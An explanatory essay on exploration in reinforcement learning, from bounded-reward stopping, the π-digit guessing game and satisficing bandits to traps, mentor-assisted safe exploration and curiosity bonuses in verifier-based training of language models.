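A search that can always widen its range never runs out of untried options, so the agent or its designer has to decide when more searching is no longer worthwhile. The usual answer is that exploration ends by itself. Arumugam and colleagues explain that if rewards are bounded, some optimal policy eventually only exploits, even when there are infinitely many actions.

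With bounded rewards, there is an optimal policy that assigns a single action to each *state of knowledge*, meaning everything the agent has learned so far. If the student who is paid for guessing digits of π submits only digits she already knows, the teacher's answer tells her nothing new. The next day she is in the same state of knowledge, so the policy selects the same action, and she keeps exploiting forever. When rewards are random, repeating an action can still teach the agent something, so its knowledge takes longer to stop changing.

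### How a ceiling on reward ends exploration

An agent that maximises expected reward can explore without any curiosity reward. In a small example from the blog post *Emergent Exploration*, an agent stands in a room that gives no reward. The room next door is equally likely to be good, giving a reward of 1 for every step spent there, or bad, giving −1. If the agent has L steps left, trying that room yields L if it is good and −1 if it is bad, because the agent leaves a bad room after one step. The average is (L − 1)/2, so an agent with more than one step left tries the room. It then stops exploring, because one step is enough to learn whether the room is good or bad.

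*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a case in which an agent stops exploring without learning whether a lever will ever give a reward. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to "never" and ¼ to "from the first step", and spreads the rest over later steps. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a one-step delay reduces the value of everything that follows by a tenth.

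At the start, one pull of the second lever is worthwhile. The agent keeps that lever if it pays and otherwise returns to the first, which gives an average value per step of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying. Now suppose the agent tries the lever at step 100 and it fails. The probability that it never pays has risen to 102/103. Even if the lever were certain to pay on the next pull in every remaining case, another attempt would be worth only

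(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455.

The agent returns to the first lever permanently, although the second might start paying later. It can stop exploring because the second lever can never pay more than 1. If there were no limit on what the second lever might pay, a 1 in 103 chance of a payout could still justify another pull.

### The game of guessing digits

The π game removes that limit. In the formal version that Arumugam and colleagues analyse, each "digit" of the secret sequence is a positive whole number, and smaller numbers are more likely. If the agent tries 1, then 2, then 3, each guess at the next digit has the same chance of being right, however many have failed. With the numbers used here, that chance is ¼. A correct string of k digits pays 2^k, a wrong one costs 2^(k−1), and an empty string pays 1. (In the paper's notation, α = 2 is the factor by which each digit raises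 the reward, and τ = 4 is the average number of guesses that a digit takes.)

Suppose the agent knows the first k digits. Exploiting them earns 2^k. Guessing one more digit earns, on average,

¼ × 2^(k+1) − ¾ × 2^k = −¼ × 2^k.

A round of exploring therefore loses points, and leaves the agent with 1.25 × 2^k fewer than if it had exploited. But it also has a one in four chance of raising the reward in every later round by 2^k. If the agent exploits for r rounds afterwards, the expected gain is r × ¼ × 2^k, which exceeds 1.25 × 2^k when r is more than 5.

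The number of digits already known cancels out of this comparison, so an agent that knows a thousand digits has as much reason to look for the next one as an agent that knows none. In the lever example, by contrast, each failure made another attempt less attractive.

### What the theorems establish

Total rewards in an endless game can be infinite, so Arumugam and colleagues compare running totals. They call a policy optimal if, in the long run, it never falls behind any other policy by more than a negligible amount. They prove two results about this game, provided the agent does not discount later rewards too steeply (with these numbers, the discount factor has to be above 0.89):

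- An agent that always explores is never optimal, because every round of exploring loses points on average and the agent never collects the reward for what it has learned.
- An agent that stops exploring is never optimal, because learning one more digit before stopping would eventually put it ahead.

A third theorem is that, for any fixed number of rounds, some policy that exploits with the same probability in every round does at least as well as every other policy. The paper conjectures that this probability approaches (α + 1)/(α + τ), which is one half here, as the number of rounds grows. It suggests a possible way to prove this but does not give a proof.

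The first two results are sound, and the calculation above shows why. The third theorem and the conjecture are doubtful. If an agent exploits with probability p and explores otherwise, its expected total over T rounds is

(1.25p − 0.25) × (gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1), where g = 1 + (1 − p)/4.

The first factor is the average reward per round for an agent that knows no digits yet, and g is the average growth of that reward from one round to the next. The formula gives these totals for 100 rounds:

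| Policy | Expected total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always submit the empty string | 100 |
| Always explore | −4.9 billion |
| Exploit half the time, at random | 390,000 |
| Exploit a quarter of the time, at random | 9.7 million |
| Explore for 95 rounds, then exploit for 5 | 6.4 billion |

Exploiting a quarter of the time does far better than exploiting half the time, and is close to the best fixed probability for 100 rounds. The best probability is about 20.5 per cent for 1,000 rounds, and approaches 20 per cent as the game gets longer. The conjecture that half is best therefore looks wrong for expected totals. The policy in the last row also does better than any fixed probability, which contradicts the third theorem. The proof of that theorem compares the random mixture only with certain families of policies, none of which switches from exploring to exploiting at a set round.

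Rare lucky runs dominate these averages. After 95 rounds of exploring, a typical agent knows about 24 digits, but the average reward per round corresponds to knowing almost 31. A designer who gets only one run might reasonably prefer a policy with a lower average and less risk.

If the designer knows when the agent's work will end, the agent should explore for most of that time and then switch to exploiting. If there is no last round, no switching time is best, because switching later would always earn more reward, but never switching earns none. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal policy, as they define it, may not exist. Exploring at a steady rate is then a reasonable compromise, but the theory does not determine which rate to use.

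### Aiming at something learnable

An agent in the π game can never learn the best action, because that would require learning infinitely many digits. In other tasks, the best action exists but would take too long to find. A practical response is to choose a *learning target*, something useful that the agent can learn in the time it has, and explore only to learn that. Settling for a good enough option is called *satisficing*, a term associated with the economist Herbert Simon.

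*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows how much an agent can gain by settling for a good enough arm. In its simplest example, there are a huge number of arms, each with a fixed reward between 0 and 1 that a single pull reveals exactly. With infinitely many arms, some untried arm is always better than everything the agent has tried, so Thompson sampling draws a new arm every time. Its reward averages 0.5 per round, even after it finds an arm that gives 0.99.

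Satisficing Thompson sampling tries arms until it finds one within ε of the best possible reward, then keeps it. This takes 1/ε tries on average, however many arms there are. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can set ε = 0.1. It then tries about 10 arms and loses about 0.5 on each, for a regret of about 5. The arm it keeps is on average 0.05 below the maximum. The later rounds count as much as about 100 undiscounted ones, so this shortfall adds about 5 to the regret. The total is about 10, compared with 50 for ordinary Thompson sampling. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the total is about 100, compared with 5,000 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

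An agent needs less information to identify a nearly optimal arm than to identify the best one. Identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the maximum takes about 4.7 bits, even with infinitely many arms, while identifying the best of a million arms takes about 20 bits.

A target can have several stages. Russo and Van Roy describe a website with an enormous number of advertisements, each with known features, such as bright colours or a celebrity's picture, and some appeal that those features don't explain. The agent can first learn which features work best, then accept the first sufficiently good advertisement that has them. Treating all advertisements with the same features as equally good would be simpler, but the agent might then settle on a poor one.

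Satisficing can also help when the best action keeps changing. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out that if the environment changes too quickly, the agent cannot learn about each change in time to use it. Expecting the agent to take the best action at every moment is then unreasonable, so the paper instead sets as the target a sequence of actions that the agent can learn from less information.

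Arumugam and colleagues tested a learning target on a reduced π game, in which the agent had to find only the first two digits. Ordinary Thompson sampling guessed both digits at once and needed at most 90 periods. *Rate-distortion Thompson sampling* instead computes a target that requires as little information as possible while keeping the expected squared loss in reward below a threshold. It worked on the first digit and then the second, and needed at most 20 periods.

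The comparison is more a demonstration than a test, because the researchers adjusted the threshold so that the agent would learn the digits in order, and so supplied the most useful fact about the game themselves. With ten possibilities for each digit, counting gives the same limit of 20. The reduced game also had only 100 actions and a highest reward, so it lacked both features that make the full game hard. The experiment shows that a well-chosen target saves time, but not how an agent would find one in a task whose structure nobody understands.

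### Why enough exploration leads into traps

In the π game, an agent that guesses wrong loses points it can earn back. Cohen and colleagues studied what happens when some mistakes are permanent. They showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that explores enough to guarantee it will eventually act optimally in every environment ends up either destroyed or unable to be destroyed.

*Asymptotic optimality* is a guarantee about the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could still achieve. The strong form requires this gap to shrink to zero. The weak form, which Thompson sampling and BayesExp satisfy, requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero. Neither form rules out falling into a trap, because both compare the agent only with what it can still achieve from its current situation.

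The result for the strong form rests on three assumptions:

- **A guarantee for every computable environment.** The agent must eventually do well in any world that a computer program could describe, including worlds that nobody expects.
- **No heaven.** In the real environment, no course of action brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever. Occasional maximum rewards are allowed.
- **A recurring danger.** The agent keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some fixed sequence of actions would destroy it with at least a certain probability.

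The argument works by contradiction. Suppose a machine has a red button that the agent can press every day:

1. Assume that the agent presses the button a limited number of times, say seven, and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that the eighth press brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never presses the button an eighth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
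4. In the second world, pressing the button would be worth the maximum every day. The agent keeps earning noticeably less, because by assumption its rewards in the real world do not approach the maximum.
5. The agent therefore falls short of optimality in the second world. A computer program could describe that world, so this breaks the guarantee.

The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to any sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any situation that keeps recurring. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Over an endless run, either the agent is destroyed or the opportunity disappears. The conclusion is much the same for the weak form of optimality, except that the situation has to recur with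 a positive long-run frequency.

In this argument, an imagined paradise forces the agent to keep testing a dangerous action, which is the reverse of the argument about dogmatic priors, where an imagined punishment kept the agent from testing a harmless one.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it loses the ability to cause its own destruction. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, this would be a huge loss of capacity. The term fits less well for a robot whose owner has fenced off a cliff, since the robot may lose nothing it needs. The theorem doesn't specify how soon the danger arrives, so an agent with a short working life might never encounter it.

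The first assumption invites the most doubt. In an online discussion, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up some knowledge and risking destruction.

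The objection weakens the result as a prediction about practical agents. A designer can drop the guarantee for bizarre worlds, and the agent may then leave the red button alone. The theorem likewise does not apply to the agent with two levers, which stops testing the second lever once success is too unlikely. But how long such an agent explores depends on its prior, so maximising expected reward does not ensure that it will stop in time.

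### Assumptions that remove the danger

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two unlabelled doors. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. An agent that knows nothing else cannot be sure of choosing correctly, and no exploration strategy can help, because the agent cannot try one door and then switch to the other. Any guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption.

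The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every mistake, either because it can get from any state to any other or because someone regularly resets it. This is true of most video games, so methods developed on them need no protection against traps. It is not true of a car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Designers can sometimes make the assumption true by training in a simulator or by removing the worst dangers from a real environment. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

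Alternatively, the agent can start out knowing what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes guarantees that assume the agent knows a safe policy at the outset, observes the safety cost of its actions and is periodically reset. These assumptions are reasonable for a factory robot with a tested emergency stop, but not for an agent in an unexamined environment.

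### Letting a mentor explore

A third possibility is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or hands control to a mentor, a person or a trusted program. The more it expects to learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

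Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor therefore falls to zero. By then it can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy, and it will not keep choosing a policy it expects to be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, provided its discounting gives little weight to the distant future.

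Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid, where each trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. This was an easy test of safety because the mentor knew where every trap was. Even in theory, Mentee is safe only when it explores, because it could still enter a trap while exploiting a mistaken belief.

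A mentor who demonstrates actions can protect against dangers that a mentor who only vetoes them may miss. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some complicated dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise it as dangerous when an agent starts on it.

Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to environments where the agent may never see the same state twice. Their agent compares its situation with earlier ones in which it asked the mentor for help. If one is similar enough and the mentor chose the action the agent now intends to take, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks for help. The method assumes that an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. The agent needs a way to measure similarity, but it does not have to observe rewards.

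One proof shows that if an agent can ask a mentor for help, both its average regret relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks can fall toward zero over time. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one. But the new bound is weak when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers, the limit on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10.

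An agent can ask fewer questions if people can repair the damage it causes. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to recognise and avoid states they could not leave alone, such as one in which a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If an agent entered such a state anyway, it asked for help. These agents needed less practice and fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. Asking for help afterwards works for a fallen object, which someone can pick up, but would be too late for a destroyed robot.

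### Making the agent pessimistic

An agent with a mentor can also choose its actions more cautiously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that selects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It asks the mentor for an action if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

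Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designer never describes the event. Suppose nobody has ever flooded the laboratory. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly, except that all rewards become zero after a flood. No evidence can count against this model until a flood happens. If the agent's pessimism β is high enough, it therefore includes this model in its worst case and expects to gain nothing from causing a flood. The method deliberately uses the same construction as a dogmatic prior.

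The required pessimism can be extreme. The theorem limits the probability of failure to

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the probability of its flood-fearing twin relative to it. If w is 1 per cent and c is 0.1, keeping the limit at 5 per cent requires β = 99.995 per cent. The agent must also have models complex enough to detect the event, and calculating its beliefs is impractical except with very simple models.

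Pessimism also discourages useful novelty, because the agent cannot distinguish an unprecedented disaster from an unprecedented success. The agent can still improve on its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

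### Setting an exploration budget

These results suggest a procedure with three questions. The first applies to each action, and the other two to the task as a whole.

1. **Can the agent undo its errors?** If an action might have permanent effects, the agent should have no budget for trying it alone. The designer can move the test into a simulator, make the damage repairable or set aside some of a mentor's time. The budget for such actions is then a number of questions to the mentor. The remaining steps apply to actions whose costs the agent can recover.

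2. **Is the reward capped?** A cap limits what further search can be worth. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per round, the maximum is 1, and 1,000 rounds remain. If it earns nothing while exploring, more than 100 rounds of exploring cannot pay for themselves, even if it then finds the maximum. Without a cap, the designer should plan to keep exploring and reserve time at the end for exploiting.

3. **Does a partial discovery help with the next one?** If it does, as in the π game, the agent should aim for the next piece and review its budget after each discovery. If it does not, satisficing gives a starting point. When rewards are spread evenly and one test reveals each exactly, the search should take about the square root of the number of rounds that matter, so about 10 tries for 100 rounds and 100 tries for 10,000.

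A rough check can then decide whether one more round of exploring is worthwhile:

rounds left × chance of a discovery × gain per round > cost of exploring for one round.

In the π game, this gives the threshold of five remaining rounds. The chance and the gain are estimates based on a prior, so a poor prior can make the result wrong. The check also leaves out later discoveries that the next one would make possible, so it can stop the search too early.

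The corridor with the coin shows how much the third question matters. Suppose the agent has a million tries left and must submit all 20 keys at once, learning only whether the whole sequence is right. Each guess has one chance in 1.1 trillion of finding a prize worth 1 point per try, so its expected gain is about a millionth of a point, far less than the 0.01 the agent gives up by ignoring the coin. If the agent can instead see which door it has reached, it needs at most 61 tries to find the prize and should start searching immediately.

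## Exploration when training language models

The corridor was hopeless for an agent that had to submit all 20 keys at once and learned only whether the whole sequence worked. Language models usually train on mathematics and programming problems under the same conditions. The model writes a complete answer, and a program called a *verifier* compares it with a known solution or runs the code against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise.

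A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If it can choose among 100,000 tokens at each position, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, and a worked solution can be thousands of tokens long. A limit on length makes the set of answers finite, but no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of it.

### The base model as a prior

Almost all of those texts are gibberish. Training is possible only because it starts from a *base model*, a language model that has learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which, but has not yet been through reinforcement learning. The base model is the agent's first policy and its prior. It puts most of its probability on grammatical sentences and plausible steps, so the agent hardly ever tries anything else.

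How much this helps depends on the length of the solution. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The whole solution is then right in about one attempt in 194 (0.9⁵⁰). If the probability per step is 0.5, the model succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A training program can easily collect 200 attempts at a problem, but not 10¹⁵. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better than this, because one wrong step need not ruin the answer.

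The *support* of a model is the set of answers it gives with more than negligible probability. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so "negligible" here means too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

### How training narrows the search

A round of training has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16.
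2. **Check.** The verifier gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1.
3. **Reinforce.** The program makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of worse-than-average answers less probable.

GRPO, a common algorithm, calculates a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model's chance of success is 1 in 1,000, all eight are wrong in more than 99 per cent of rounds.

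The same procedure favours the methods the model already uses most. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the model uses the first in 30 per cent of its answers and the second in 3 per cent. The verifier rewards both equally, but the first produces ten successes for every one from the second. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per method, the first method's score rises ten times as fast, so its lead grows. Once nearly every answer is right, the updates almost stop and the second method stays rare.

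Researchers call the general version of this *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it typically falls during training, often early and sharply.

The narrowing also spreads to problems that the model has not solved. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training problems a model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the number its base model solved in the same number of samples. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. It also gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems than the base model did. This is surprising because a problem the model has never answered correctly produces no reward signal, so the model should keep answering it as the base model does. Song and colleagues conclude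 that when training narrows a model's answers to the problems it can solve, it also narrows its answers to the rest.

### Measuring what a model can reach

The usual way to measure a model's reach is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but pass@256 is 23 per cent. The score for a set of problems is the average over the set.

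Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. For example, a base model might solve one of two test problems in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. Its pass@1 across the two problems is 16 per cent and its pass@256 is over 99 per cent. If training raises the first success rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.01 per cent, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@256 falls to 51 per cent, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

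Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They used six sets of mathematics problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images, although most of those models had already had some further training.

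The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily.

Loss of entropy explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues raised the entropy of the trained model's output to match the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

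### Does training find anything new?

Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from these results that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not give it new ones. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to give, but this check used only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

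*Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's written solutions, provided a more informative comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its own base model at every k. A network of that size could therefore represent the solutions that reinforcement learning had failed to find.

Other researchers are divided. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, list Wu, Xuan and colleagues' *The Invisible Leash* among the works that found trained models confined to the base model's support. On the other side, they cite Wen, Liu and colleagues, who argue that training with a verifier improves a base model's reasoning. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, cite two more arguments for that side, that training for much longer expands the set of problems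 a model can solve and that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

The two sides can disagree about the same facts when a problem combines skills. Suppose a problem requires two skills, and the base model gets each right 1 per cent of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 2.5 per cent. If training on simpler problems raises each skill to 90 per cent, the model will solve the combined problem 81 per cent of the time. The solution was, for practical purposes, outside the base model's support, even though each skill was within it. Whether to call the result "new" is partly a matter of definition, and the practical question is how often such transfer happens.

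Ordinary training did not produce enough exploration in the tests that Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. They trained models to operate phone apps, call software tools, write programs and direct a simulated household robot. They first sampled each base model until doubling the number of attempts solved no further tasks. None of the standard methods they tried raised a trained model's single-attempt success rate above the share of tasks its base model had solved across all those attempts. Their own method did so in two of the four settings.

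### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@k shows that sampling can find correct answers in practice, but a low pass@k does not show that the model cannot produce them. If 256 attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. When a model stops solving a problem after training, the training may only have made correct solutions rarer.

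Lucky guesses can also inflate the score. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 256 guesses (k = 256) have a 23 per cent chance of including the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain the base models' lead, though the AIME sample is tiny. Programs that have to pass a full set of tests are much harder to guess.

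The measure is also a weak indicator of how useful a model is. A user who receives 256 answers still has to find the right one, which is easy with a verifier but may be impossible without one. For a user who reads only the first answer, a rise in pass@1 from 26 to 42 per cent is a large gain, whatever happens at k = 256.

After training, models often fail in one attempt on problems the base model can solve given many. Yue and colleagues ran six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same problems, and for every algorithm the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A designer can therefore improve a model a great deal without leaving the base model's support.

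### Why the base model can be a barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu have worked out how the cost of training depends on the base model, in a setting simple enough for proofs. Let α be the base model's chance of giving the correct answer to a problem. To reach an average success rate of 1 − ε on problems where that chance is at least α, the number of answers that the verifier has to check grows as

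(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ (gamma) describes how clearly the correct next token stands out from the others. The 1/α term is the average number of attempts up to the first success, as it was for the random agent in the corridor.

For a problem outside the support, the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random. If an answer has N tokens with A choices for each, α is about 1/A^N, and the work required grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The proof covers the worst case, but in that case it applies to every method that learns only from final-answer rewards and the base model.

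This barrier limits how far training can practically reduce the average error. If 5 per cent of problems lie outside the base model's support, training can perfect the model's answers to the rest, but pushing the error well below 5 per cent requires solving some of the problems that take an exponential number of attempts. In the worst case, more pretraining on worked examples does not avoid this barrier. By the time a base model has seen enough examples to bring those problems into its support, it has nearly reached the target error without any reinforcement learning.

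Step-by-step rewards avoid the barrier. If a verifier checks each token as the model writes it, the model can try alternatives at one position until it finds the right one, then move on. For N positions with A choices each, the worst-case number of tries then scales with N × A instead of A^N. With 20 positions and four choices, that is 80 instead of 1.1 trillion. The door-by-door search needs at most 61 tries for the same reason.

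A small simulation supported this. The model wrote sequences of 128 tokens, each chosen from 32 options, in response to 32 types of prompt. For four of those types, the base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 updates with 1,024 prompts each, training on final answers had not improved any of the four, while training with step-by-step rewards had raised their average success rate.

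Real training differs from this setting in several ways:

- **The model is linear.** Training adjusts only a final layer that weighs a fixed set of features. In real training, the features usually change too.
- **Each problem has exactly one correct text.** Real verifiers accept any wording that leads to the right result, which makes α larger.
- **Some setting of the weights gets everything right.** It has to prefer the correct next token to every alternative by at least γ, at every position.
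- **The step-by-step verifier never makes a mistake.** Judging a half-finished proof is much harder than comparing a final number with the answer key.

The exponential scaling is also a worst-case result, so practice on easier problems may still make a harder one solvable, as in the example of two combined skills. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for the barrier in a real model by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and its base version. Neither produced a correct answer to the hardest problems. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6 per cent.

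### What to count as new

If standard training narrows the search, a curiosity reward is the obvious remedy. Each method needs a coarser measure of novelty than counting exact texts, because a long text almost never occurs twice. Counting raw game screens fails for the same reason.

| What counts as new | How the program detects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A final answer the model has seldom given | It counts each answer | Useless where results rarely repeat |
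| Wording the model considers improbable | It reads off the model's own probabilities | Nonsense is improbable too |
| A response whose value is uncertain | It compares several estimates of future reward | Needs several value estimates |
| An unfamiliar internal representation | It compares the network's activity across answers | Depends on how good the representation is |
| A different plan | The model states its plan in words first | Needs a model that can plan |

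**Final answers.** Song and colleagues noticed that a model may write endless different solutions to a mathematics problem but reaches few enough final answers to count, on average fewer than 50 per problem even in large samples. Their first bonus was 1/√N for an answer that had come up N times. It helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve its results on new ones. They suspect that the bonus kept sending the model back to answers already marked wrong. Repeating an action can teach an agent something in a game with random outcomes, but repeating a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gives the same result every time.

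Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus makes it positive the first three times an answer appears, zero the fourth time and negative after that. With this change, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base did better on new problems in most settings than they did with plain GRPO.

A third version ignored history and penalised answers that repeated others in the same group. It solved fewer training problems but left the final model with more variety. On unsolved problems, it gave 5.4 different answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.8 for plain GRPO. Counting over the whole of training therefore suits a model that will answer once, while penalising repeats within a group suits one that will make many attempts for a verifier to check.

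*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines two exploration bonuses. The first is based on *perplexity*, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words it wrote. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The second is based on the disagreement between several estimates of expected reward, and resembles the ensemble bonus described earlier. Together they added about 3 points to scores on AIME problems. According to Dai and colleagues, the perplexity bonus penalises confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers.

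**Rare correct answers.** He and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, which gives a larger reward for a correct answer if the model was unlikely to produce it. In the example of the two methods, the rarer one would earn more, which counteracts the imbalance. The model cannot earn the bonus by writing nonsense, because only correct answers qualify.

**Internal representations.** Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested that rule against a bonus of their own. They average the activity of the network's last layer over a whole answer, which gives a list of numbers h. The bonus is

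curiosity reward = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where the matrix Σ summarises the lists for other answers. If every list has length 1 and Σ starts as the identity matrix, an answer that points in an entirely new direction has a bonus of 1. After n answers in the same direction, the bonus falls to 1/(n + 1). The formula therefore works like a count that treats similar answers as partly the same.

On AIME 2024, a model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO solved in 256. Plain GRPO fell below the base model when both had many attempts at each problem, as Yue and colleagues had also found, and the bonus prevented this. The rule that rewards rare correct answers was slightly better up to about 64 attempts and worse beyond that. The test has only 30 problems, so small differences are weak evidence.

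The same measure can also be used to choose among finished answers, without any training. The program samples a large pool of answers and sends the most varied ones to the verifier first. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the average number of checks needed to find a correct answer by about 50 per cent on four of five tasks. Weak models gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed when the researchers sampled a pool at a high *temperature*, which makes improbable tokens more common. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being right, which would be a version of the noisy-TV problem for language models.

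### Exploring plans instead of words

Counting final answers does not work for an agent that operates a phone or writes a program, because there are too many ways to succeed. Szot and colleagues instead make the model explore at the level of plans. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in plain language, and then acts on it. Two further changes to the sampling produce variety:

- **Mixed temperature.** The program samples the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one. The plans then vary widely, while the model carries out each one carefully.
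- **Reflection.** In some attempts, the model sees a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and has to criticise it and propose another. In others, it sees one that worked and has to write a variation.

One phone task required the agent to change a file's extension by opening a menu. When the researchers sampled 16 actions in the ordinary way, the taps landed on slightly different points of the wrong box. With different strategies, the taps spread over several parts of the screen, and one tap opened the menu.

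On the 606 hard programming tasks used for training, the base model solved 69 per cent at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best standard method reached 64 per cent with a single attempt per task, and strategy-guided exploration reached 73 per cent. On unseen programming tasks, strategy-guided exploration had a success rate of 29.2 per cent, compared with 22.0 for GRPO and 13.5 for the base model. It also did better than GRPO on unseen tasks in the other three settings.

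This is the best evidence here that training can get past a limit that thousands of ordinary samples could not. The new solutions may still have been within the base model's support in some sense. Sampling at mixed temperatures also raised the untrained model's success rate within 16 attempts, so different sampling may have found some of those solutions without training. During training, the model also saw error messages from earlier failures, which separate attempts at the same task do not share.

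The method depends on a model that can already plan. A model with 600 million parameters scored close to zero with or without the method. The trained agent is also slower, because it writes a strategy before every action.

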